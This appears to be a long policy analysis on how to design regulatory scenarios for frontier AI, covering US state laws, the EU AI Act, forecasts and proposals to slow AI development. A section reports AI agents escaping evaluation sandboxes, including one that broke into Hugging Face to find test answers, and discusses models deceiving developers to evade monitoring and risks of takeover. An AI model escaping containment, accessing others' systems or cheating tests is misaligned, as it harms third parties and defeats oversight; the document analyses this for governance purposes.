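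### The cut-off date

AI law changes so quickly that moving a scenario's cut-off date by a few months can alter the baseline. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and in May 2026 its governor signed a replacement. EPIC, a civil liberties group quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements". A scenario with a June 2026 cut-off would leave out the older law, but one with an April cut-off would keep it permanently, just as the NGFS scenarios keep climate laws that governments have since repealed.

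The European Union has also delayed part of its main AI law, the AI Act. The act was due to impose duties in August 2026 on "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use in hiring, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed those duties. For stand-alone systems, they now begin on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The postponement took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. The regulation did not delay the duties for general-purpose models, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* points out, and those duties matter most to the companies with safety frameworks.

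Officials will keep making decisions under existing laws after the cut-off, so the scenario also needs a rule for those decisions. For example, the European Commission can decide that a model poses "systemic risk", which gives its provider extra duties. A new office in New York's financial regulator can write new rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A reasonable compromise is to include decisions about individual cases but exclude new general rules.

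The scenario in this section has a cut-off date of 5 December 2026. The day before, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies in December or January. The Commission already has the power to open them, so the scenario can include the investigations, but not any new law that results from them.

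### The rules in December 2026

The US still has no comprehensive federal AI law, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2 December 2026). Three states have filled part of the gap. The earliest of their laws, *California SB 53* (State of California, 2025), puts most of its duties on "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it, which gives the framework some legal force.

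New York's RAISE Act requires the same frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) adds yearly independent audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws have in effect set a national standard, because the leading developers will operate in these states as well as elsewhere in the country.

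| Law | Who has to comply | Main duties | Start date | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of models with systemic risk | Assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, maintain cybersecurity | August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | 3% of yearly sales |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Mainly companies that supply or use AI in sensitive areas | Safety and quality requirements for each system | December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products | 3% of yearly sales |
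| California SB 53 | Mostly large frontier developers | Framework, transparency reports, summaries of risks from internal use, incident reports within 15 days | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Mostly large frontier developers | Framework, transparency reports, incident reports within 72 hours | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Mostly large frontier developers | Transparency and incident reports, then a framework and yearly audits | January 2027, with the framework and audits from January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
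| US federal law | Nobody | No comprehensive AI law | None | None |

The state laws concentrate on catastrophic risk. California, New York and Illinois all define this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. None of the laws in the table requires a developer to wait for government approval of a new general-purpose model.

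### Laws that have not started yet

On the cut-off date, the New York and Illinois laws and the EU's high-risk duties had not yet taken effect. If the scenario counts only rules already in force, American developers have 15 days to report most incidents throughout the scenario, and the law never requires an independent audit. If it also counts laws enacted but not yet in force, the time limit falls to 72 hours in January 2027, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), and independent audits begin a year later.

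It makes more sense to count enacted laws, because they will take effect unless a new political decision stops them. Current policy therefore gets stricter for a while. It tightens further in August 2027, when the EU's general-purpose duties extend to models that were on the market before August 2025, according to ITM (2025). The last scheduled changes, in 2030, concern older public-sector systems and matter little to developers of general-purpose models.

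However, the EU's late postponement shows that a start date written into law can change. A tester could therefore run a second version of the scenario that counts only the rules already in force. If the plan does much worse in that version, it depends heavily on laws that politicians could change before they take effect.

### How much enforcement to assume

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the general-purpose duties since 2 August 2026. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the Office has sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging that the documents they had supplied voluntarily were insufficient. The Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, in force since 10 August, sets out how officials get access to a model and how they run a case that could end in a fine. But the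 Office had made no finding of a breach by the cut-off date, and it is small, with 40 staff working on AI safety according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

The state laws are harder to judge. New York and Illinois have no enforcement record yet, and in California only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53. The fines are also small. A $1 million fine is less than an hour's revenue for a developer that earns $10 billion a year, whereas a fine of 3% of yearly revenue would be $300 million. A state lawsuit could still damage a developer's reputation with customers and investors, but the fine alone would be unlikely to stop a company that expected to gain a lot by releasing a model early.

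Assuming that every developer obeys every rule would therefore be optimistic. The central version of the scenario could instead assume that authorities keep their present powers and staff, and act on breaches that become public. That matches the EU inquiry, which followed incidents the companies had disclosed themselves. A separate run with full compliance would show the most that existing laws could achieve. A run with no enforcement belongs in the absent-governance scenario.

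### What companies do voluntarily

Much of the public's protection from dangerous models comes from precautions that the law does not require. A tester could assume that these voluntary precautions stay as they were on the cut-off date, continue their recent trend, or weaken as companies compete.

The trend is hard to use because the evidence from 2026 points in both directions. In February, Anthropic dropped its duty to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place, but in November it delayed training its next model to improve safety. A tester could extrapolate from either decision. Freezing current policy is simpler and allows a fair comparison with other scenarios, much as the fixed-plan assumption did in the bank tests.

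Erosion of company commitments is still worth a separate run because it would also weaken developers' legal duties. SB 53 requires developers to comply with their own frameworks, but lets them change a framework if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that replaced a firm promise with a vague one would then have a weaker legal duty without any change to the statute.

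The assumption about competitors may affect the result more than any other. Rivals' precautions can change even if the tested developer's plan stays fixed. For example, Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' protections could lapse if one close rival's safeguards weakened. A tester should therefore state its assumptions about rivals separately from those about the tested developer.

Two settings for laws not yet in force, two for enforcement and three for voluntary practice give 12 possible versions of the scenario. Running the central version and then changing one setting at a time would be more manageable, since it takes five runs. However, these runs would miss the effect of settings changing together, which some may do. Weak enforcement, for instance, could allow voluntary precautions to erode.

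### A model that escapes during a test

The incidents behind the EU inquiry show how hard it can be to tell what current policy covers. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* describes an OpenAI evaluation, begun on 9 July 2026, of how well models could exploit software flaws. An agent used an unknown flaw to reach the internet from its test environment, then broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. Anthropic afterwards checked more than 140,000 of its own evaluation runs and found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems. The models were supposed to be isolated, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet.

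Suppose something similar happens in the scenario in March 2028. A large developer in California has a new, unreleased model that its engineers use for their own work. During a security test, the model escapes and damages the computers of a German logistics company. The damage costs $20 million, and nobody is hurt.

Under SB 53, the developer should already have sent California summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. It should also have followed its own framework, which must cover the possibility that a model gets around oversight. It would not have had to publish a transparency report, because that is required only when a developer makes a model available to others.

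The developer may not have to report the escape at all. California counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

- Someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

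Nobody was hurt in this case, and $20 million is far below $1 billion. Only the last category might apply, if the model hid what it was doing. The developer could not easily use the exception for evaluations, because it had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. Illinois uses the same four categories, so its 72-hour limit applies only if the escape is a critical safety incident. Its yearly audit would cover whether the developer had followed its framework, but possibly not until months later.

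EU law is less clear because of an exemption for research. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, quotes Article 2(8), under which the AI Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" before a model is placed on the market or put into service. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) defines placing a model on the market as first making it available in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. The developer has not released its model, so it could argue that the whole episode falls outside the Act.

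One reply to this argument is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, although it is debatable whether that includes a laboratory test that reaches the real world by accident. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that officials would not apply the rules during testing, but that the AI Act would apply once a model had escaped and affected the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the 2026 incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

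Apollo Research's reading fits the hypothetical case best. On that reading, Article 2(8) exempts a model only until it is first deployed, even if that deployment is inside the company. The developer's engineers already use the model for their work, so the developer has arguably put it into service and lost the exemption. Apollo Research acknowledges some uncertainty about general-purpose models. The official's argument relies on where the effects were felt, which seems weaker as a reading of the text because the exemption depends on whether a model is on the market or in service. No court has settled the matter, so a tester should run the case both with and without the exemption.

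The exemption would be much harder to use if the model were already on sale, since it covers only activity before then. General law also still applies. The duties in SB 53 add to those in other laws, so the logistics company could still try to sue for its losses. A scenario that listed only AI laws would leave this out.

Voluntary disclosure could matter more than any of these rules. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that in 2026 both companies told the Commission about their incidents before publishing them. If companies stopped doing this, an escape in 2028 might stay secret, in which case an authority that acts only on public breaches would do nothing.

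### Fixed rules in a changing world

A current-policy scenario holds the rules fixed while AI keeps changing, so the same rule can cover more or less of the danger over time. As computing power gets cheaper, more models cross the states' threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and the laws cover more of them. But developers also find ways to build equally capable models with less computing power. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ operations in 2026 and the amount needed halves every year. By 2030, a developer could build a model with that ability using one sixteenth as much, or about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, and the state laws would not apply to it.

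California's legislators wrote into SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. A state department must review the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but it can only recommend changes. The scenario therefore assumes that the department keeps reporting that the threshold is out of date and that the legislature never acts.

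Coverage can also shrink if companies use their best models mainly in-house. California and Illinois require a transparency report only when a developer makes a model available to others. If a developer kept its most capable model to itself for a year to speed up its research, the state would receive periodic risk summaries, but the public would get no report on the model until its release.

Other parts of SB 53 are more robust. The law excludes risk from information that is already public in a substantially similar form, but only if the public source is not a foundation model (the law's term for a broadly trained, general-purpose model). A careless release by one company therefore does not weaken the requirements for other companies. Meta's framework lacked this protection because its test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack.

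Enforcement can weaken without budget cuts if the number of models grows. If the AI Office's 40 safety staff oversaw ten models, each model would have four people, but with 40 models each would have only one. A tester who holds enforcement constant has to specify whether this means constant staff or constant attention to each model. Constant staff is the more natural meaning of current policy.

### From current policy to absent governance

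Governance becomes weaker than current policy if governments repeal rules, override them or stop enforcing them. These changes can remove very different amounts of protection, so an absent-governance scenario should specify which one has happened.

Repeal usually affects one law at a time. If Illinois repealed SB 315, developers would no longer have to hire independent auditors, but most of their other duties would remain under California and New York law. A state can also weaken its law before any court rules against it, as Colorado did when it replaced its 2024 law while lawsuits by xAI and the US Justice Department were still undecided.

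Federal pre-emption, in which national law overrides state law, could remove all three state laws at once. SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. EPIC argues that a president cannot override state law by executive order. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were increasingly regulating AI anyway.

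Pre-emption weakens governance only if the federal rules are weaker than the state rules they replace. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would have barred states from adding new duties for developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. In November, one of its sponsors proposed letting stronger state laws remain in force. The bill had not become law by the cut-off date, so neither version belongs in the current-policy scenario. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) judged in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the direction of federal AI policy was still unclear after the November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers.

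Non-enforcement is the hardest of these changes to detect because the laws stay in place. The AI Office could fail to act on the companies' answers, or a state attorney general could decide that AI cases are not worth the cost. Developers might continue to publish frameworks for years without anyone checking whether they follow their own commitments. A tester could represent this by keeping the duties to publish documents and assuming that developers ignore any rule when complying would cost them more than the bad publicity from breaking it.

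All of these changes can be partial. If Congress overrode the three state laws without replacing them, a developer that wanted to sell its models in Europe would still have to meet the EU's requirements. A test that assumed no regulation anywhere would be closer to a worst case.

### The light-touch scenario

Researchers have already written scenarios in which governments do little. The fullest is probably in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit focused on the risk of human extinction from AI. Barnett and Scher describe four ways the world could respond to advanced AI and rate how dangerous each would be.

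| Scenario | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Countries build the means to stop dangerous AI work, then stop it together | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | The US government races to build advanced AI and control it worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Private companies develop AI with little government intervention | High | High | Medium | Medium |
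| Threat of Sabotage | Countries hold each other back by threatening to sabotage AI projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Lock-in means the world gets stuck with harmful values or conditions, such as a permanent global dictatorship. The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements, and they favour the first scenario.

Light-Touch is closest to a current-policy scenario, since Barnett and Scher base it on the world as it was in 2025. They expect companies to race each other and fail to stop foreign states from stealing their models. They also expect developers to release highly capable models openly, which would make it easier for terrorists to build biological weapons.

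More government involvement does not necessarily mean more regulation. In the US National Project scenario, a government could take over AI development and secure the models against theft while still racing ahead without adequate safeguards. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of misuse as lower than under Light-Touch, but the risk of losing control of AI as equally high and the risk of war as greater. A scenario test should therefore treat regulation and government involvement as separate settings. Barnett and Scher suggest one useful combination, in which the government requires strong security and helps provide it but otherwise leaves companies in charge.

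Barnett and Scher wrote their four scenarios to organise about 400 research questions, and Light-Touch would need more detail before anyone could use it to test a particular plan. It does not distinguish a world with today's laws from one without them, which matters more now that California's law is in force and the EU can fine developers. A tester would have to add the cut-off date and the other three decisions, a range of dates when models might cross each capability threshold, and a description of competitors' safeguards. They would also need a way to measure the result, such as how long a dangerous model is in use without its planned protections.

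Barnett and Scher doubt that a current-policy world can last. They expect governments to step in once private companies can build AI that seriously affects national security, for example by helping to create new weapons of mass destruction. If they are right, a scenario in which AI reaches that level and governments still do nothing for ten years may be inconsistent, not just unlikely.

Governments sometimes fail to act on obvious dangers, so the objection does not rule out current-policy scenarios for AI, but it is a good reason to keep them short. The NGFS can hold climate policy fixed until 2100 because its scenario does not depend on a technology that could transform politics within a few years. For AI, three or four years from the cut-off would cover every scheduled change in the rules for general-purpose models, plus some time after the last one. A tester who wanted a longer scenario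 would have to explain why governments still had not acted, for instance because Congress was deadlocked or because they believed new rules would help China.

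## Defining a delayed-policy scenario for AI

A delayed-policy scenario begins like the current-policy one, and then much stricter rules take effect on a date the tester chooses. The earlier example, in which a developer expected a law on outside testing in January 2028 and got it three years late, specified little more than that date. The tester also has to decide what ends the delay, how strict the late rules are, whether developers expect them, and whether other countries act at the same time.

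| Choice | Possible starting point | Alternative | What the alternative would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the delay | One year, to January 2029 | Three years, to January 2031 | More models cross capability thresholds before the rules arrive, and more customers depend on them |
| What ends it | A serious accident | An election or a build-up of test results | Legislators have longer to draft, and are less likely to focus on the last accident |
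| Strictness | Outside tests and a power to block models | An international cap on capabilities | The rules disrupt developers more but leave more time for safety work |
| Expectations | Nobody knows the date | Congress announces the date years ahead | Developers can prepare, or can rush models out before the deadline |
| Other countries | The US acts alone | The US and China act together | Developers can slow down for longer without losing ground abroad, but the rules take longer to set up |

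In the climate scenarios, firms that foresee a high carbon price build fewer coal plants, so an expected policy does less damage than a surprise. For AI, advance notice could help or harm, depending on which models the law covers. If the late law will apply to every model in use, a developer that knows the date has a reason to hire testers early. But if it exempts models already on sale, the developer has a reason to release as much as possible beforehand, and an announced date could do more harm than a surprise.

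Legislators can write the length of a delay into law, as the abandoned ten-year moratorium on state AI laws would have done. Developers would have known roughly when the ban would end, but not what would follow. According to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*, Amodei objected that without a federal plan, the country would have neither state rules nor a national policy.

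### Months or capability levels

A regulatory delay can be measured in months, which suits the schedules of legislatures and courts, or by how far AI models advance before the rules arrive. Developers need the second measure because safety frameworks call for safeguards at capability thresholds. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) builds its scenarios around capability, including one in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

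The difference between the two units grew in 2026. *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. METR spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. It used an index that combines many test results into one score, which rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 afterwards, 1.9 times as fast. A one-year delay at the newer pace therefore covers as much progress as 23 months at the older one.

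That conversion is rough. Depending on METR's assumptions about how hard the tests were, the newer pace was 1.1 to 2.9 times the older one, so a year could equal 13 to 35 months of earlier progress. Most of the tests also have clear goals and easily checked results, so the index is a weaker guide to abilities that are hard to check, which may include some of the dangerous ones.

Part of any delay passes before anyone notices that a model has become dangerous. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) measures this lag in units of AI progress. It places dangers on a single scale and assumes that tests at each level have some rate of detecting a model that has reached it. If that rate is a constant *r*, then by the time a model reaches level *y*, the chance that testers have noticed it crossing the threshold *y*\* is 1 − e^(−*r*(*y* − *y*\*)).

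Suppose this scale matches METR's index and *r* is 0.1 per point. The average lag before testers notice is then 10 points past the threshold, and they have a 63% chance of noticing by that point. Models cover those 10 points in eight months at the older pace and about four at the newer one. If Congress then needs a year to pass a law, the whole delay shrinks from 20 months to 16 as AI speeds up. Measuring only in months would therefore make the problem seem smaller, even though models get 39 points past the threshold before the law arrives, up from 25.

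The best approach is probably to set the delay in months, because legislators work to dates, and then to estimate how much AI capabilities would advance in that time at two or more rates of progress.

### What could change in one year

In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. By their rough definition, a company has such AI when it would sooner dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones, even if it could hire the best people in the world. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

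If they are right, the developer in the example would have handed its research over to AI before the testing law was due. A one-year delay would then leave it without outside tests during what might be the fastest year of progress so far. The same delay would matter much less under a slower forecast. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a February research note with deliberately conservative assumptions, put the near-complete automation of AI research in late 2032. A law that came three years late would then still arrive almost two years before that automation.

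Forecasts of this kind have been unstable. In the spring, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one forecaster's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change in August. The group now estimates that AI has sped up progress to 1.7 times its earlier rate. In August, even its most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of that happening by November.

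Lifland and colleagues used several methods, which gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The earliest date came from keeping only the runs of their model that matched METR's findings. METR's report was also the biggest influence on their overall forecast, so if METR is wrong, much of the November revision is too. METR had concluded that growth in computing power could not explain the acceleration, but 凤凰网 reports that the public version omits the evidence for this. METR also estimates that AI caused about 80% of the recent acceleration, but calls this figure a guess.

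Other researchers have shortened their forecasts by less. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, written before METR's report, Ryan Greenblatt gave a bit less than a 30% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028, which was still almost twice his previous estimate. A tester does not have to decide who is right, but a delay scenario based only on the slow forecasts would leave out a possibility that well-informed people consider likely.

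### What might end the delay

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 gives some evidence of how officials respond to an accident. California sued OpenAI over the break-in on 16 November. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The European Commission's inquiries had not yet become formal investigations by early December.

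Both responses took months and relied on existing law, so they would not end the delay. But if OpenAI lost the lawsuit and had to pay for the damage its agents caused, every developer would have a stronger reason to contain its models, even without a vote in Congress. A tester could treat such a ruling as a partial end to the delay.

Some members of Congress wanted much stronger measures. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reports that in September, Representative Ro Khanna called for a ban on AI that improves itself, along with criminal penalties for developers. Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra removed from public use if the company could not guarantee its safety. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that by the end of November, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had a bill to permanently outlaw superintelligent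 AI.

None of this had become law by 5 December. An accident on this scale evidently led to strong demands but not to quick new rules. A tester who wants an accident to end the delay should therefore either make the accident considerably worse or explain why Congress was already close to acting.

Evidence of danger could also end a delay in regulation before anyone is hurt. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that light rules had felt like all that was possible, but that the risks had since become undeniable. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that showed how much AI could disrupt cybersecurity. Legislators would have more time to draft rules than they would after an accident, though test results that persuade a chief executive may not be enough for Congress.

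### Two candidates for the late rules

Two proposals from 2026 are detailed enough to use as the late rules. The milder one is the legislation Amodei outlined in November. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out its main provisions, which would apply only to frontier developers. Developers would have to assess the risks whenever they started to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and the government or licensed outsiders would test the model. Regulators could block its training, internal use or release. After building a much more capable model, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help develop the next one, except for safety work. An expert agency would set capability thresholds that developers could not pass without matching improvements in safety.

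The stricter candidate is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), a scenario subtitled "Plan A". It recommends, rather than predicts, that the US and China delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, from 2030 to 2040. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the scenario, explains how the delay would work. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down an estimated 98.5% of existing ones, and move the chips to data centres that each side can inspect. Companies can still train models there, but only up to a capability limit that both countries raise together.

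| | Amodei's proposal | AI 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The US | The US and China, with other countries joining later |
| Main tools | Tests, a power to block models, a waiting period, capability thresholds | Control of chips, monitored data centres, a shared limit on capability |
| Delay to superintelligence | About four months from a 60-day wait, and an unknown amount from the other rules | Ten years |
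| Largest uncertainty | Where the agency would set the thresholds | Whether the agreement would last |

The four-month figure comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which used one of the AI Futures Project's models. The delay is short because researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait, and it is only slightly worse. A 14-day wait like Anthropic's would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Amodei has argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If longer waits kept adding delay at no more than the same rate, gaining even one year would require waits of about six months.

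That calculation leaves out the capability thresholds, which could slow progress far more if the agency set them strictly. Because Amodei proposes no values for these thresholds, a tester using his plan would have to invent some, and the results would depend heavily on them.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) writes that many years of slowdown are necessary and doubts that the US could achieve this alone. But AI 2040 could not take effect immediately because, according to Astral Codex Ten, the technology for monitoring the data centres would take a year or two to get ready. A scenario in which the full agreement arrives a month after an unexpected accident would therefore be inconsistent unless somebody had already prepared for the agreement. Amodei's rules would be easier to introduce quickly, although the agency would still need qualified testers.

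### Does waiting make the rules harsher?

Delaying climate policy makes later emissions cuts steeper because the carbon budget is fixed. AI has no such budget, so the claim that late AI rules will be harsher needs a different justification.

Releasing a model's weights makes late regulation less effective, but only sometimes stricter. Once the weights are public, anyone can copy them, and no later law can recall every copy. Before the release, a government needs to regulate only one company. Afterwards, it may have to police thousands of users or the hardware they run the model on. It could instead regulate only new models, but that law would be milder and the danger from the released model would remain.

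Falling hardware requirements make a similar problem worse. Astral Codex Ten argues that agreements such as AI 2040 become impossible once a university laboratory has enough computing power to train a dangerous AI, because either country could hide the machines. Preventing that might take measures that seem authoritarian. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic wanted to stop researchers from sharing new algorithms, since nobody can withdraw a published idea. One of the scenario's authors replied that such limits would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. A long enough delay could therefore leave governments choosing between very intrusive rules and ineffective ones.

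Dependence on deployed AI systems makes strict rules more harmful, but may also make governments less likely to adopt them. Removing a model from use, as Van Hollen demanded, causes little disruption if people use it mainly for drafting emails, but could cause serious harm if hospitals and electricity networks rely on it. The same rule therefore does more damage after a long delay. But politicians will know this and may exempt existing systems, so late rules could easily have milder requirements. The climate scenarios fix a temperature target that forces governments to act despite the cost, whereas nothing forces a government to regulate AI strictly.

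AI that speeds up its own development is the best argument for harsher late rules. Amodei wrote in September that capabilities must advance more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Suppose that AI becomes too dangerous to control after another 60 points on METR's index, it advances 29 points a year, and the necessary safety research will take four more years. Rules that begin now must hold progress to 60 ÷ 4 = 15 points a year, about half the present pace.

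| Delay | Points left | Safety work left | Highest safe pace | Share of the present pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 4 years | 15 points a year | 52% |
| 1 year | 31 | 3 years | 10 points a year | 36% |
| 2 years | 2 | 2 years | 1 point a year | 3% |

After a two-year delay, only a near-complete halt would be enough. If AI starts *D* points below the dangerous level and advances *p* points a year, and the safety work takes *S* years, the highest safe pace after a delay of *d* years is (*D* − *pd*) ÷ (*S* − *d*). This pace falls with each year of delay only if *D* ÷ *S* is less than *p*, meaning that AI would reach the dangerous level before the safety work was finished. Otherwise, no slowdown is needed and delay does not make the rules harsher.

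A danger threshold can work much like a carbon budget, though nobody knows where the threshold is or how long the safety work will take. AI might also shorten the four years by speeding up safety research. Lifland doubts that, even with that help, researchers are only a year or two from finding a way to align superintelligent AI with high confidence.

A serious accident might also lead to a rushed and severe law. The demands in Congress after July make this plausible, but the response was a lawsuit and requests for information. A rushed law may also be narrow instead of strict. After an escape from a test environment, for example, legislators might impose detailed rules on test environments and do nothing about biological weapons.

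Delay seems likely to make rules more costly or less effective, but whether it makes them stricter depends on what governments decide. A tester should therefore run the same delay with both Amodei's rules and those in AI 2040.

### The case for waiting

Early rules can be wrong, and supporters of waiting expect later ones to be better informed. Anthropic used to hold a version of this view. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the company had mostly pushed for transparency because the risks were not clear enough for precise regulation. InfoCom's *Η Anthropic θέλει κρατικό έλεγχο για AI μοντέλα υψηλού κινδύνου* (2026) adds that Amodei saw the transparency rules as a way to keep options open for later.

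Anthropic's June 2026 plan was much more specific. It called for mandatory outside tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. It would cover developers that trained models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research. The June plan focused on tests before release. Amodei's November version also covers the start of training and internal use, which matters because OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal evaluation between the two proposals.

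However, much of that learning depended on disclosure. OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of their incidents, and METR had access to Anthropic's data. A government that waits without requiring reports may learn little. At its strongest, this argument therefore supports passing transparency rules early and stricter ones later, rather than having no rules.

Some mistakes are also harder to undo than others, and nobody can recall model weights once they are published. Congress can amend a bad law, and Anthropic wants an annual review of the criteria that decide which developers are covered. But bad laws can last for decades if companies build their business around them, so early regulation has lasting risks too. A tester could represent the benefit of waiting by making late rules better targeted than early ones only if developers had to report during the delay.

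### How much time is left for safety work

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes plans for preventing AI systems from pursuing goals their developers did not intend, and ranks them by how much political will they need. With less political will, developers have less lead time, meaning time they can spend on safety before competition forces them to move on.

| Plan | Who supports it | Lead time |
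|---|---|---|
| A | Many governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company, with limited computing power | Little or none |
| E | Almost nobody | None |

Greenblatt's Plan A shares its name with the later AI 2040 scenario and also relies on international agreement. He personally estimates a 7% risk that AI takes over under Plan A, compared with 75% under Plan E. Time explains only part of the difference, since a world capable of Plan A would probably also spend more on safety and make fewer mistakes.

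A developer that writes its safety plan for Plan B assumes that government will give it at least a year. Until the law takes effect, the developer has only the time available under Plan C or D. Suppose its safety research needs 18 months and its lead over competitors is six months. If the law takes effect in time to hold everyone back, the developer can finish. If the law is a year late, the developer may have to use a dangerous model with a third of the research done, or let its competitors pass it. The late law could still force the developer to stop using the model, but it couldn't make up for the lost research time.

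Greenblatt concludes that most effort should go into Plans C and D, which depend mainly on people inside AI companies. The same priority makes sense for a company facing delayed regulation, because those plans cover the period before governments act.

Foreign competitors limit how much time a national law can provide. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American progress. If US companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese companies would also have to wait about six months longer to learn from it. ChinaTalk therefore thinks the US could slow down alone without necessarily losing its lead, though it would lose a substantial part of that lead if it limited computing power or automated research.

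Lifland reaches a different conclusion largely because he thinks the safety work will take many years, far longer than the US lead over China. He would pause research in the US first, partly to show China that the US is serious, and then negotiate an agreement. The US could probably regulate alone if the safety work needs only months. But if it needs ten years, someone testing a plan on the assumption that the US acts alone should also assume that the work will be unfinished when China catches up.

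### Rules that bind the wrong companies

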